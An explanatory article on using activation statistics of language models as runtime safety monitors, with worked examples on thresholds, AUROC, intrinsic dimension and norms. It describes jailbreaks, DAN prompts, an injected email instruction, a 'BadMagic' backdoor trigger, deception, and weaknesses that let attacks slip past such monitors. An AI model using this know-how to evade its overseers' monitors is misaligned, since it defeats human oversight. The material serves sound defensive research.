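# Summary statistics of activation geometry as runtime monitors for language models

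## What a runtime monitor reads and how its alarms are judged

A runtime monitor for a language model is software that runs alongside the model while it serves users and raises an alarm when a request or an answer looks wrong. The most familiar kind passes the text to a second language model and acts on the result. An activation monitor uses the long lists of numbers that the first model computes while processing the prompt and producing the answer. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, and many of them are available before the model outputs its first word.

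The simplest activation monitors use a fixed formula to reduce a model's activations to a few numbers, called summary statistics, and compare these with a threshold. Examples include the length of an activation vector and its distance from the usual average. Such monitors are appealing because nobody has to collect examples of attacks first. How far an operator should trust the alarm depends on which vectors went into the formula and what the operator hopes to catch.

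### From prompt to activations

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of fixed length. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Within a layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detection, uses the common notation of *h* with a subscript *t* for the token and a superscript ℓ for the layer.

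Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore yields 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers.

In models of this type, each token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*). Many monitors read only that position. To generate an answer, the model multiplies the last token's final-layer activation by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. That token then passes through all the layers, producing a new activation at each, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

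### Where a monitor reads and what an alarm does

A monitor that reads during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, can stop a request before the user sees anything. Monitoring during generation provides more evidence, such as signs that the model has begun to comply with a harmful request, but the user may already have seen part of the answer.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that makes these choices explicit. The operator names a layer and a position, such as the last prompt token or every generated token. The monitor can run inline, so that generation waits for it, or asynchronously, so that it observes without slowing the answer. It returns one of three signals: continue, flag or abort. The paper's first code example computes a summary statistic, the length of the layer 6 activation at GPT-2's last prompt token, and aborts if the result is 500 or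 more. The example shows how to use the library and is not a tested detector. After an abort in vLLM, a widely used serving engine that processes many requests in one batch, Khatri expects at least one more token to come out before the request stops.

An alarm can lead to a refusal or to further checks. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) present LCF, a monitor that reads the last prompt token at every layer during prefill and replaces the answer with a safe fallback message if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic use a lightweight first-stage monitor to pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal, so that stage can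 flag more exchanges. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds. Scores below the lower one pass, scores above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the cases in between.

A fourth response to an alarm is to steer the model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, score every prompt and response token of a 501-billion-parameter model and raise the alarm at the first token over the threshold, so that the system can push the model toward a safe response. If the model then refuses, the score should fall and the response can continue. These options matter especially for summary statistics, because a statistic too noisy to justify refusing a request may still be good enough as a first filter.

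### One vector, one prompt, many prompts

Some statistics, such as the length of the last token's activation or its distance from the normal mean, describe a single vector. They work on a prompt of any size.

Other statistics describe the token cloud, meaning the activations of all tokens in one prompt at one layer. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its points vary locally. They report that a reliable estimate needs about 500 tokens, which is longer than most short questions.

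A third group describes a population of prompts. Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 text sequences of 20 tokens each, kept only the last token's activation from each sequence, and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of points. The estimate describes the model and the body of text together, so individual sequences don't have their own values.

Confusing the last two quantities can lead an engineer to set an alarm in the wrong direction. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raised the dimension of its token cloud, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling their texts lowered the dimension of the population. The dimension is around 10 for one prompt's tokens and typically around 40 for a population. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the larger value to differences in meaning, because last tokens from unrelated prompts don't share a subject as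 tokens in one prompt do. An engineer who read only the population result might try to detect gibberish by setting an alarm for unusually low values on single prompts, and would miss the rise that shuffling causes.

A population statistic cannot by itself flag one request, because the request supplies only one point, which has no neighbors or spread to measure. Adding that point to 10,000 stored points hardly changes the estimate. An operator can instead pool recent requests and test the whole batch, which may show that something has changed without showing which request is responsible. Another option is to store the population's mean and spread and use them to measure how far each new activation lies from the population. The statistic then describes a single vector, and the population serves as the calibration set, the normal examples that show what values to expect.

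### Five targets

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards and extract harmful content. The user is the attacker.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions that override the model's assigned task. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers both direct and indirect injection, according to the OECD's summary. In indirect injection, the instructions are inside material that the model processes for a user who may have no part in the attack. One test case from Min and colleagues is an email about a $600 payment with an added instruction to ignore the user's question and answer in cipher.

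*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) defines a backdoored model as one trained to respond maliciously to texts that contain certain triggers. In the experiments of Min and colleagues, one such model answers ordinary questions normally, but replies "You are stupid!" when the word "BadMagic" is inserted into a question about database design.

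Deception is harder to define. For monitoring purposes, a model deceives when it gives a user or supervisor a false impression even though its activations encode the truth. This excludes simple errors and learned bad habits. For example, Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer by a faulty rule whenever certain names appear in the prompt, and they say this is not intentional deception. A deceptive answer can follow an ordinary prompt, so a monitor that detects only unusual input may miss it.

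Distribution shift means that inputs come from a different source than the inputs used for training or calibration. It can happen without an attack, as when a bank's chatbot receives its first questions in Portuguese. In their study of image classifiers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of shift. In covariate shift, the style changes but the correct label stays the same, as when the inputs change from photographs to cartoons. In semantic shift, new categories appear.

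Of these five, only distribution shift is defined by inputs differing from earlier ones. The other four concern harm or intent, and a statistic that measures unusualness detects them only when they make the activations unusual. As a control, Min and colleagues gave LCF 100 harmful requests in plain words, without any jailbreak template. It flagged 27% of them on Llama-3-8B, 61% on Gemma-2-9B, 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. It flagged 92% to 100% of "DAN" prompts, which are elaborate role-play templates that tell the model to drop its rules. LCF therefore detected unusual framing more reliably than harmful content, especially on the smaller models. A detector trained on labelled attacks separated the same plain requests from harmless ones almost perfectly on all four models, so the harmful content was detectable. In the jailbreak tests, LCF also flagged 13% to 22% of clean prompts.

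Li and colleagues show that unusual inputs don't always produce unusual activations. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, showed it dogs, and measured how far the dogs' activations lay from the normal ones. The distances separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance, because the classifier's training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Language models train on far broader data, so the size of the failure may differ, but the same reasoning applies. Unusual activations may not indicate an unusual input, and an unusual input may not be harmful.

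### Calibrated statistics and trained probes

To turn a fixed statistic into a monitor, an operator computes its value *s*(*x*) for a set of normal prompts and picks a threshold τ that only a small share of the values exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) > τ. Min and colleagues use 200 clean examples and aim for a false alarm rate of 10%. They score each example against statistics refitted on the other 199, because including an example in the fit would make it look more normal than it should. On fresh clean prompts in the backdoor tests, the average false alarm rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model, which they attribute to the small sample. The calibration data also have to match the deployment. Calibration on a set of general instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code.

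A threshold is harder to set for monitoring during generation, because every new token is another chance to cross it. A threshold that 5% of individual tokens exceed would trigger an alarm on nearly every long answer. *TERM* (2026), a study of jailbreak defense, instead records the highest score in each harmless training sequence and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of those maxima exceed it.

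A trained probe gets its score in another way. In the setup of Kramár and colleagues, each training sequence has a label, harmful or harmless, and a matrix *X* that holds one activation per token from a middle layer. Training adjusts a function *f* and an offset *b* until σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*), a number between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. The monitor flags a new sequence if that number exceeds τ. In the simplest case, a linear probe, *f* multiplies each activation by a learned weight vector *w* and averages the results over the tokens:

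*f*(*X*) = (1/*n*) · Σⱼ *w*·*x*ⱼ

A probe's weights pick out whatever direction separates harmful from harmless examples, even if nothing about that direction is unusual. This is its advantage over a fixed statistic, but training it requires labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled chunks of text. A probe also needs normal data to set τ, and it can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones.

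Some published "geometric" detectors belong partly to both kinds. Viswanathan and colleagues compute the intrinsic dimension of a prompt at each layer, using a fixed formula and no labels. They then train a linear classifier on the resulting profile, using 3,000 jailbreak and 3,000 benign prompts, and reach 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets. The classifier learns from the labels which layers matter and whether a high or a low dimension is suspicious. The result is therefore good evidence that the profile contains information about attacks, but much weaker evidence that an alarm calibrated only on normal prompts would catch them. *What Intermediate Layers Know* adopts a stricter requirement, that the score be computed from the frozen model's activations with no additional training.

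### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a monitor scores ten prompts. The four attacks score 10, 9, 7 and 4, and the six normal prompts score 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The detection rate is the share of attacks above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of normal prompts above it. Both depend on where the operator puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Normal prompts flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
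|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 6.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 3.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |

Plotting detection rate against false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal prompt. In this example, four attacks and six normal prompts make 24 pairs. The attacks scoring 10 and 9 each outscore all six normal prompts, the one scoring 7 outscores five, and the one scoring 4 outscores three. The attack scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

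If the attacks had tended to score low, the AUROC would have fallen below 0.5. The statistic might still be useful with the alarm set for low values, but whoever sets the alarm has to know the direction beforehand. *TERM* used its training data, which included jailbreaks, to choose the direction for each signal it compared. A monitor can therefore depend on labels even when its formula doesn't use them.

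Detector performance also varies by model and task, so a high AUROC on one model and task is a poor guide to results on another. Johnston and colleagues fitted anomaly detectors on trusted examples, sometimes adding unlabelled test data, and used them to detect when a model had switched to its faulty rule. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC averaged over detectors ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but was 0.53 on judging sentiment. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral 7B and 0.49 for Llama, though both models had learned the faulty rule.

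AUROC also averages over thresholds that no operator would use. In the ten-prompt example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.83 misses half the attacks when its threshold allows no false alarms. The false positive rate depends on which normal prompts the testers chose. Kramár and colleagues measure it separately on unrelated traffic and on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Detection and false positive rates can also be counted in different units. The monitor of Alfano and colleagues detects 93.1% of harmful *chunks* at a threshold calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign *traces*, which are whole interactions that may contain many chunks.

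Published monitors use very different thresholds. LCF raises false alarms on 12% to 16% of clean prompts in its backdoor tests, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' production system flags 0.05% of all traffic. The first rate covers only clean prompts and the second covers all traffic, but almost all real traffic is harmless. When attacks are that rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

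## Intrinsic dimension

A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because a point on its surface can move in only two independent directions. Similarly, a prompt's token cloud has an intrinsic dimension of about ten, although each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers. An attack that arranges words strangely might change this dimension, but so might the length or genre of a harmless prompt, and several of the experiments below do not rule out those other causes.

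### Distances to the two nearest neighbors

The most common estimators compare distances between neighboring points. Take one token's activation, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest activations in the cloud. Assume that the points nearby are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, so that the volume of a ball of radius *r* grows as *r*^*d*. If the second neighbor lies at distance *r*₂, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within a fraction *t* of the radius is therefore *t*^*d*. It follows that the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ obeys a power law:

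P(μ > *m*) = *m*^(−*d*), for *m* ≥ 1

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbor is usually almost as far away as its second nearest, and the ratio of the two distances is close to 1.

To estimate *d* from *N* tokens, we look for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. The power law gives each ratio a probability density of *d*·μ^(−*d*−1), so the log-likelihood of all *N* ratios is *N* log *d* − (*d* + 1) Σ log μᵢ. Its derivative with respect to *d*, *N*/*d* − Σ log μᵢ, equals zero at

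*d̂* = *N* / Σ log(*r*₂/*r*₁)

The estimated dimension is one divided by the mean log ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor to its distance to its nearest neighbor. If the mean log ratio is 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10, and a typical second neighbor is about 10.5% farther away than the first. On a flat surface, which has dimension 2, the mean log ratio is 0.5 and the second neighbor is typically 65% farther away.

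Facco and colleagues introduced this estimator, TwoNN, in 2017. Because it uses only ratios, doubling the length of every activation doesn't change the result. But it needs many points. If the ratios were independent, the standard error would be about *d*/√*N*. For a ten-dimensional cloud, the error is about 0.3 with 1,000 tokens and 2 with 25 tokens, and many questions to a chatbot are closer to 25 tokens long.

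GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, uses more distant neighbors. It compares the distance to neighbor *n*₂ with the distance to neighbor *n*₁, usually with *n*₂ = 2*n*₁, and picks the *d* that best fits this density:

*f*(μ) = *d* (μ^*d* − 1)^(*n*₂−*n*₁−1) / [μ^((*n*₂−1)*d*+1) · B(*n*₂−*n*₁, *n*₁)]

B is the beta function, which makes the total probability equal 1. With *n*₁ = 1 and *n*₂ = 2, the formula reduces to the TwoNN density. A wider neighborhood makes the estimate less sensitive to small-scale noise, but it requires the points to be evenly spread over a larger region.

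Viswanathan and colleagues use the second and fourth neighbors for most of their results. They checked the even-spread assumption on six prompts and found that density around a typical token stays roughly constant out to about 20 neighbors. On one prompt they also plotted the ratios for neighbors 1 and 2, which fell on the straight line that the power law predicts. The same plot for neighbors 2 and 4 was curved, and they call for a more sophisticated test. GRIDE's density for those neighbors isn't a pure power law even on ideal data, so the curve is not in itself a sign of a problem. Two other estimators gave qualitatively similar results.

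### Local intrinsic dimension

GRIDE combines the ratios from a whole cloud of points into one estimate, while local intrinsic dimension (LID) is estimated separately for each point. LID suits a monitor that has only one vector per prompt, because the monitor can compare that vector with a stored set of others.

One way to compute it is the method of moments. Let *w* be the distance from a point to its *k*th-nearest neighbor. If the neighbors are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the share of them within distance *r* is (*r*/*w*)^*d*, and their mean distance is

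*m* = *w* · *d*/(*d* + 1)

Solving for *d* gives the estimator, the mean divided by the maximum minus the mean:

*d̂* = *m*/(*w* − *m*)

If the farthest neighbor is at distance 1 and the others average 0.9, the estimate is 9. If they average 0.95, it is 19. The estimate becomes unstable when the neighbors are all about equally far away, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Some versions of this formula have an extra factor *k* in front, which is easy to misread. The general estimator averages the distances raised to some power *p*, which gives *d̂* = *p*·*m*ₚ/(*w*^*p* − *m*ₚ), where *m*ₚ is the average of *r*^*p*. Authors often write the power as *k*, which is also a common symbol for the number of neighbors. The factor is correct if the distances have been raised to the *k*th power, but with plain distances and 20 neighbors it would make every estimate 20 times too large. The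 pseudocode for CurvaLID, a prompt detector discussed below, averages the *k* − 1 nearest distances and omits the factor, which agrees with the derivation. A constant factor would not change how prompts rank, so AUROC would be unaffected, but a threshold set with one version would be wrong for the other.

LID became a detection method through work on adversarial images, which have small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma et al., 2018) argues that earlier detectors missed some of these images because they looked for low density, meaning few familiar examples nearby. LID instead measures how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance, so two images at the same average distance from their neighbors can have different LID values. Adversarial images tended to have high LID. Attackers who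 knew about the detector later found ways around it.

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang applied the idea to language models in 2024, using the LID of a model's activations to predict whether its answers to questions were true. Their results are evidence about errors rather than deception. Other work used intrinsic dimension to recognize machine-written text. Text from early GPT models had a lower dimension than human writing, but the gap shrank with newer models. An alarm calibrated on one generation of models could similarly become less reliable on later ones.

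### What changes a prompt's dimension

Viswanathan and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of intrinsic dimension in language models. They ran 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large collection of documents from 22 sources, through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They cut every text to its first 1,024 tokens so that differences in length could not affect the comparison. The dimension generally rises to a peak in the early to middle layers and then falls, although in OPT the peak comes around layer 20 of 32.

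The dimension rises gradually with the degree of shuffling. When the researchers cut texts into blocks and shuffled the blocks, the peak grew higher as the blocks shrank toward single tokens. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia text, they kept the word order but replaced some of the words with random, unrelated words. Replacing 10% of the words already raised the average dimension, and the rise usually leveled off at around 40% to 60%. The dimension therefore responds to partial incoherence as well as to complete gibberish. However, an attack can make up a smaller share of the text than any the experiment tested. For example, a 20-token nonsense suffix is only 4% of a 500-token prompt.

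Dimension also rises with surprisal, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens, average surprisal is

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

In all four models, texts with higher surprisal had higher-dimensional token clouds, and the correlation appeared from the early layers onward. In OPT, the rank correlation reached about 0.7. Earlier studies that estimated a single dimension for a whole population of last tokens found correlations between 0.13 and 0.51 for OPT, and a broader comparison across models gave −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

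Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. The scores are a linear function of the last layer's activations, so the cloud of scores and the cloud of activations should have similar dimensions. In Llama, the logarithms of those dimensions correlate at 0.98. A higher-dimensional cloud of scores should tend to produce more spread-out probabilities, which means higher entropy. Entropy is the surprisal expected under the model's own probabilities, so average entropy and average surprisal should nearly match over many tokens, as they do in Llama.

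The middle step is the weakest. The argument for it is a toy case in which the model divides probability among *D* candidate tokens and every possible division is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*D*) − 1 ≈ log *D* − 0.42

That gives 1.93 for 10 candidates and 4.19 for 100, so entropy grows with the logarithm of *D*. Real models don't divide probability this way, and nobody has proved the relation for realistic scores. The measured correlation between entropy and the log dimension of Llama's scores is 0.6, which accounts for only about 36% of the variation.

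The relation between intrinsic dimension and entropy is even less regular at intermediate layers. A tuned lens is a set of small trained maps, one per layer, that turn intermediate activations into next-token predictions. The blog post *intrinsic dimension of prompts in llms* argues that because these predictions come directly from the activations, the geometry of the activations should reflect the predictions' entropy. Dimension does track this entropy in GPT-2 from the early layers and in Pythia from the middle layers. In Llama, however, the correlation is about −0.5 around layer 20, so an engineer who treated high dimension there as a sign of uncertainty would have the direction backwards. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

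In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues find no correlation between intrinsic dimension and entropy-based measures after controlling for length, which casts further doubt on the link. Length can't explain the earlier positive result, because those texts all had 1,024 tokens. The choice of texts, models or estimator might explain it, but it is hard to say without testing both designs on the same data. Pedashenko and colleagues also find that intrinsic dimension is lower for scientific prose than for creative writing. This matters for jailbreak detection, since many jailbreaks are written as stories or role-play.

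If intrinsic dimension mostly tracks surprisal, an operator could compute surprisal directly from the model's output probabilities and skip the search for neighbors. If the two are independent, dimension may add information, but then the softmax argument is no reason to expect that information to be about attacks.

### Malicious and benign prompts in Llama

Viswanathan and colleagues provide the main evidence that the dimension of a guarded model's own token clouds can help detect attacks. They fitted a logistic regression classifier to dimension profiles made of GRIDE estimates from Llama 3 8B, training on 80% of each dataset and testing on the rest, over five splits. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on tuned-lens entropy at each layer and ran two ready-made safety models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. All prompts had 500 to 1,000 tokens, and half were benign, so guessing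 would score 0.50.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Tuned-lens entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The large lead over the safety models overstates the method's advantage, because the logistic regression learned from thousands of examples from the same dataset as its test prompts, while the safety models applied their own general policies. Llama Guard, for instance, checks for specific categories of harmful content, and a prompt may be labeled a jailbreak for other reasons. Tuned-lens entropy is a fairer comparison because its classifier had the same training examples. It did better on two datasets and much worse on the third.

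The classifier based on intrinsic dimension was clearly more accurate than the other only on the third dataset, Jailbreak, and even there it was less accurate on shorter prompts. The next table gives the accuracy of both classifiers by prompt length.

| Prompt length in tokens | Malicious: dimension / entropy | Jailbreak: dimension / entropy | Attack: dimension / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
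| 200–300 | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| 300–400 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| 400–500 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
| 500–600 | 0.97 / 0.92 | no result | 0.97 / 0.88 |

Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on short prompts to the estimator having fewer points. That fits the steady improvement on Malicious but doesn't fit Jailbreak very well, where accuracy is 0.68 at 400 to 500 tokens and 0.92 on the main set of 500 to 1,000. Going from 450 tokens to 750 reduces the estimator's random error by only about 23%. Entropy should also become more precise with length, yet its accuracy drops from 0.98 to 0.65. I suspect that the long and short prompts in this dataset are different kinds of text, in which case the 0.92 may be weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

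The Attack dataset has a more obvious problem, because its jailbreaks and benign examples differ in much more than intent. Its source contained only jailbreaks, so the researchers took the benign half from the Pile, where most texts are documents, such as scientific papers, rather than requests to a chatbot. A classifier could score well by telling documents from instructions, and would then flag ordinary instructions too. Testing it on long, harmless role-play prompts would show how much of the 0.90 depends on this difference.

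There is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. The researchers also trained on one dataset and tested on the others, using only the first 15 layers, and report that the dimension-based classifier transferred well, particularly from Malicious and Attack. A classifier that had learned only to recognize Pile documents should have done poorly on datasets with other benign prompts. But the two classes may differ in style or length in the same way across datasets, and the transfer tests would not reveal this. On Attack, accuracy reaches about 85% by the middle layers, so a monitor of this kind could in principle stop a request before the model finishes processing it.

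### CurvaLID and the effect of length

CurvaLID applies local intrinsic dimension (LID) to prompts without using the guarded model. It converts each word into a vector with RoBERTa, a separate language model. A small neural network learns to classify benign prompts by source dataset (Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval or TruthfulQA). One layer of this network condenses each prompt into a single vector, and CurvaLID computes that vector's LID relative to other prompts. It also computes two measures of curvature, which capture how sharply the direction changes from one word's vector to the next. A final classifier, trained on benign and adversarial prompts, uses these three numbers to decide whether a prompt is adversarial.

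CurvaLID correctly classified 99.2% of 2,519 prompts. It flagged all the adversarial prompts from four attack collections and 1.6% of the benign ones. The average LID was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. A classifier using LID alone was about 96% accurate, so curvature adds only a few percentage points.

The developers also replaced the final classifier with two standard outlier detectors, which need no adversarial examples. Accuracy fell to about 91%. Local outlier factor caught 84% of attacks and flagged 4.7% of benign prompts, while isolation forest caught 90% and flagged 9%. These results are respectable, and more relevant to an operator who has no labelled attacks, but a 9% false alarm rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests outright.

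CurvaLID may assign a high LID to any prompt from an unfamiliar source, because its small network learns only to distinguish four benign datasets and every adversarial prompt comes from somewhere else. CurvaLID tests part of this by training on Orca and MMLU and using AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA as the benign test prompts. False alarms rose from 1.6% to 5.9%. Unfamiliarity therefore plays a part, but it is not the whole explanation, since most unfamiliar benign prompts still passed.

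A test on other languages has the same problem. CurvaLID scored 99.4% on harmful prompts in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. But the benign prompts came from the same four English datasets, so a detector that flagged anything not in English would also have scored very well. Benign prompts in the same nine languages would have shown whether CurvaLID was detecting harm or just a change of language.

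Because CurvaLID takes its measurements from a separate network, the same detector works for any language model, including one whose activations the operator can't access. But it measures only the text. If a backdoor makes a model respond to an ordinary-looking word, CurvaLID has no access to the activations that distinguish that model from a clean one.

The developers also tried measures closer to the token clouds of Viswanathan and colleagues, but these failed. They first computed the LID of each word among the other words of its prompt and averaged the results. Most datasets, benign or adversarial, had averages of around 10, with standard deviations above 100 in AlpacaEval and above 200 in the DAN jailbreaks. The words' nearest neighbors were mostly commas, full stops and common words like "the" and "to". Removing these made the values far more stable but still did not separate benign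 from adversarial prompts.

The study then estimated a single dimension for all the words in each prompt together, called global intrinsic dimension. It did not separate the classes but correlated with prompt length at 0.92. Removing punctuation and common words lowered the correlation only to 0.90. The chart shows averages for eight datasets, and if the correlation comes from those averages, it may be weaker among individual prompts. Even so, it is a serious warning for anyone planning to use the statistic on chat traffic. Half of the benign prompts in the study had at most about 106 characters, roughly 20 words, and nearest-neighbor estimates from so few points are poor.

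These negative results don't directly contradict the positive ones in Llama, because they came from RoBERTa vectors and much shorter prompts, and nobody trained a classifier on a profile across layers. But length could also have contributed to the Llama results. Viswanathan and colleagues cut every text to 1,024 tokens when they studied surprisal, to avoid a length bias, but the prompts for their classifier varied between 500 and 1,000 tokens. They don't report the accuracy of a classifier given only the token count, which would have been easy to check.

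An operator can reduce the problem by computing the dimension on a fixed number of tokens, which excludes shorter prompts, or by comparing each prompt only with calibration prompts of similar length. The second method keeps short prompts but needs enough normal examples at every length, and the estimate for a 20-word question would still be very noisy.

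## Activation norms and distance from normal activity

Unlike intrinsic dimension, an activation's length and its distance from the normal average can be computed even for a three-word question. An unusual value is hard to interpret, though, because many things unrelated to attacks affect an activation's length. A model can also change its behavior while its activations stay within their normal range.

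### What sets the norm

The norm of an activation is its length, which for a vector of *d* numbers is

‖*h*‖ = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … + *h*_*d*²)

The typical activation norm depends on the layer, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A threshold set for layer 6 therefore can't be used for layer 20.

The norm has surprisingly little effect on what the model computes next. Most current models rescale the activation before each attention or feed-forward step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version that Llama uses, leaving out a learned scale:

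RMSNorm(*h*) = √*d* · *h*/‖*h*‖

Doubling the activation vector *h* doesn't change its normalized value, so the step that uses that value gives the same output. The model then adds this output to the original vector, which changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's, so length still matters a little. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that one coordinate can grow very large without much effect on the next block's computation, so an unusual norm may have little bearing on the model's answer.

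Such large coordinates are common. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes "massive activations", single values 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than is typical for their layer. They occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, according to Sun and colleagues, the feed-forward step creates them in layer 2 and cancels them in layer 31. They persist between those layers because the other layers add far less to the same coordinates.

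Very large activations usually occur at the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the first token's activations can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first token's activation is the same for every prompt that starts with it. Many models start every prompt with the same marker, and in those models the first token's norm contains no information about the request.

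Massive activations can dominate an average norm over the prompt. Suppose the first token has a norm of 5,000 and every other token has a norm of 10. The average is about 260 for a 20-token prompt and 35 for a 200-token prompt, so an alarm based on it would mostly depend on prompt length. Using only the last token usually avoids the problem, as does leaving out the tokens with massive activations.

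*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) directly tests a norm alarm. The attack alters images so that a model that reads both images and text repeats itself endlessly. The alarm flags an output if the average norm of its activations falls below the mean for clean images. On 50 clean and 50 altered images, it caught 88% of attacks and flagged 58% of clean outputs. A threshold at the clean mean will flag roughly half of clean outputs whatever the attack, so the 58% is unsurprising. Still, the norms only weakly separate attacks from clean outputs. If both sets of norms were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about a quarter of the attacks.

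### What the norm leaves out

In high dimensions, norms can be very consistent. For example, if a vector has 1,024 independent entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, its squared norm is a sum of 1,024 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean 1,024 and standard deviation √2,048, or about 45. The norm is the square root of this sum, so it averages about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost all such vectors therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin. A vector of length 35 is only 9% longer than average but more than four standard deviations above the mean.

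In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found this shell in real text. They used a separate text encoder to turn each of 10,000 harmless instructions into a vector of 1,024 numbers, then measured each vector's distance from the mean. The distances closely followed the distribution the Gaussian model predicts.

Vectors with a norm of 35 can point in any direction, so an operator can't tell from the norm alone whether an attack, a rare language or a long table of numbers caused it. A very unusual vector can also have a typical norm. If its first entry is 32 and the rest are zero, its norm is exactly typical, even though that first entry is 32 standard deviations from its mean.

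### Mahalanobis distance

Subtracting the normal mean μ gives the distance from normal activity, ‖*h* − μ‖, but this treats all directions alike. Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much normal activations vary in each direction:

*D*²(*h*) = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair varies together. The diagonal version ignores the pairs and divides each coordinate's squared deviation by its own variance:

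*D*²(*h*) = Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²

In this second formula, the large sigma means a sum over coordinates.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. An activation that differs from the mean by 1 along the first coordinate is 0.1 standard deviations away, while one that differs by 1 along the second is 10 standard deviations away. Both are at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the mean.

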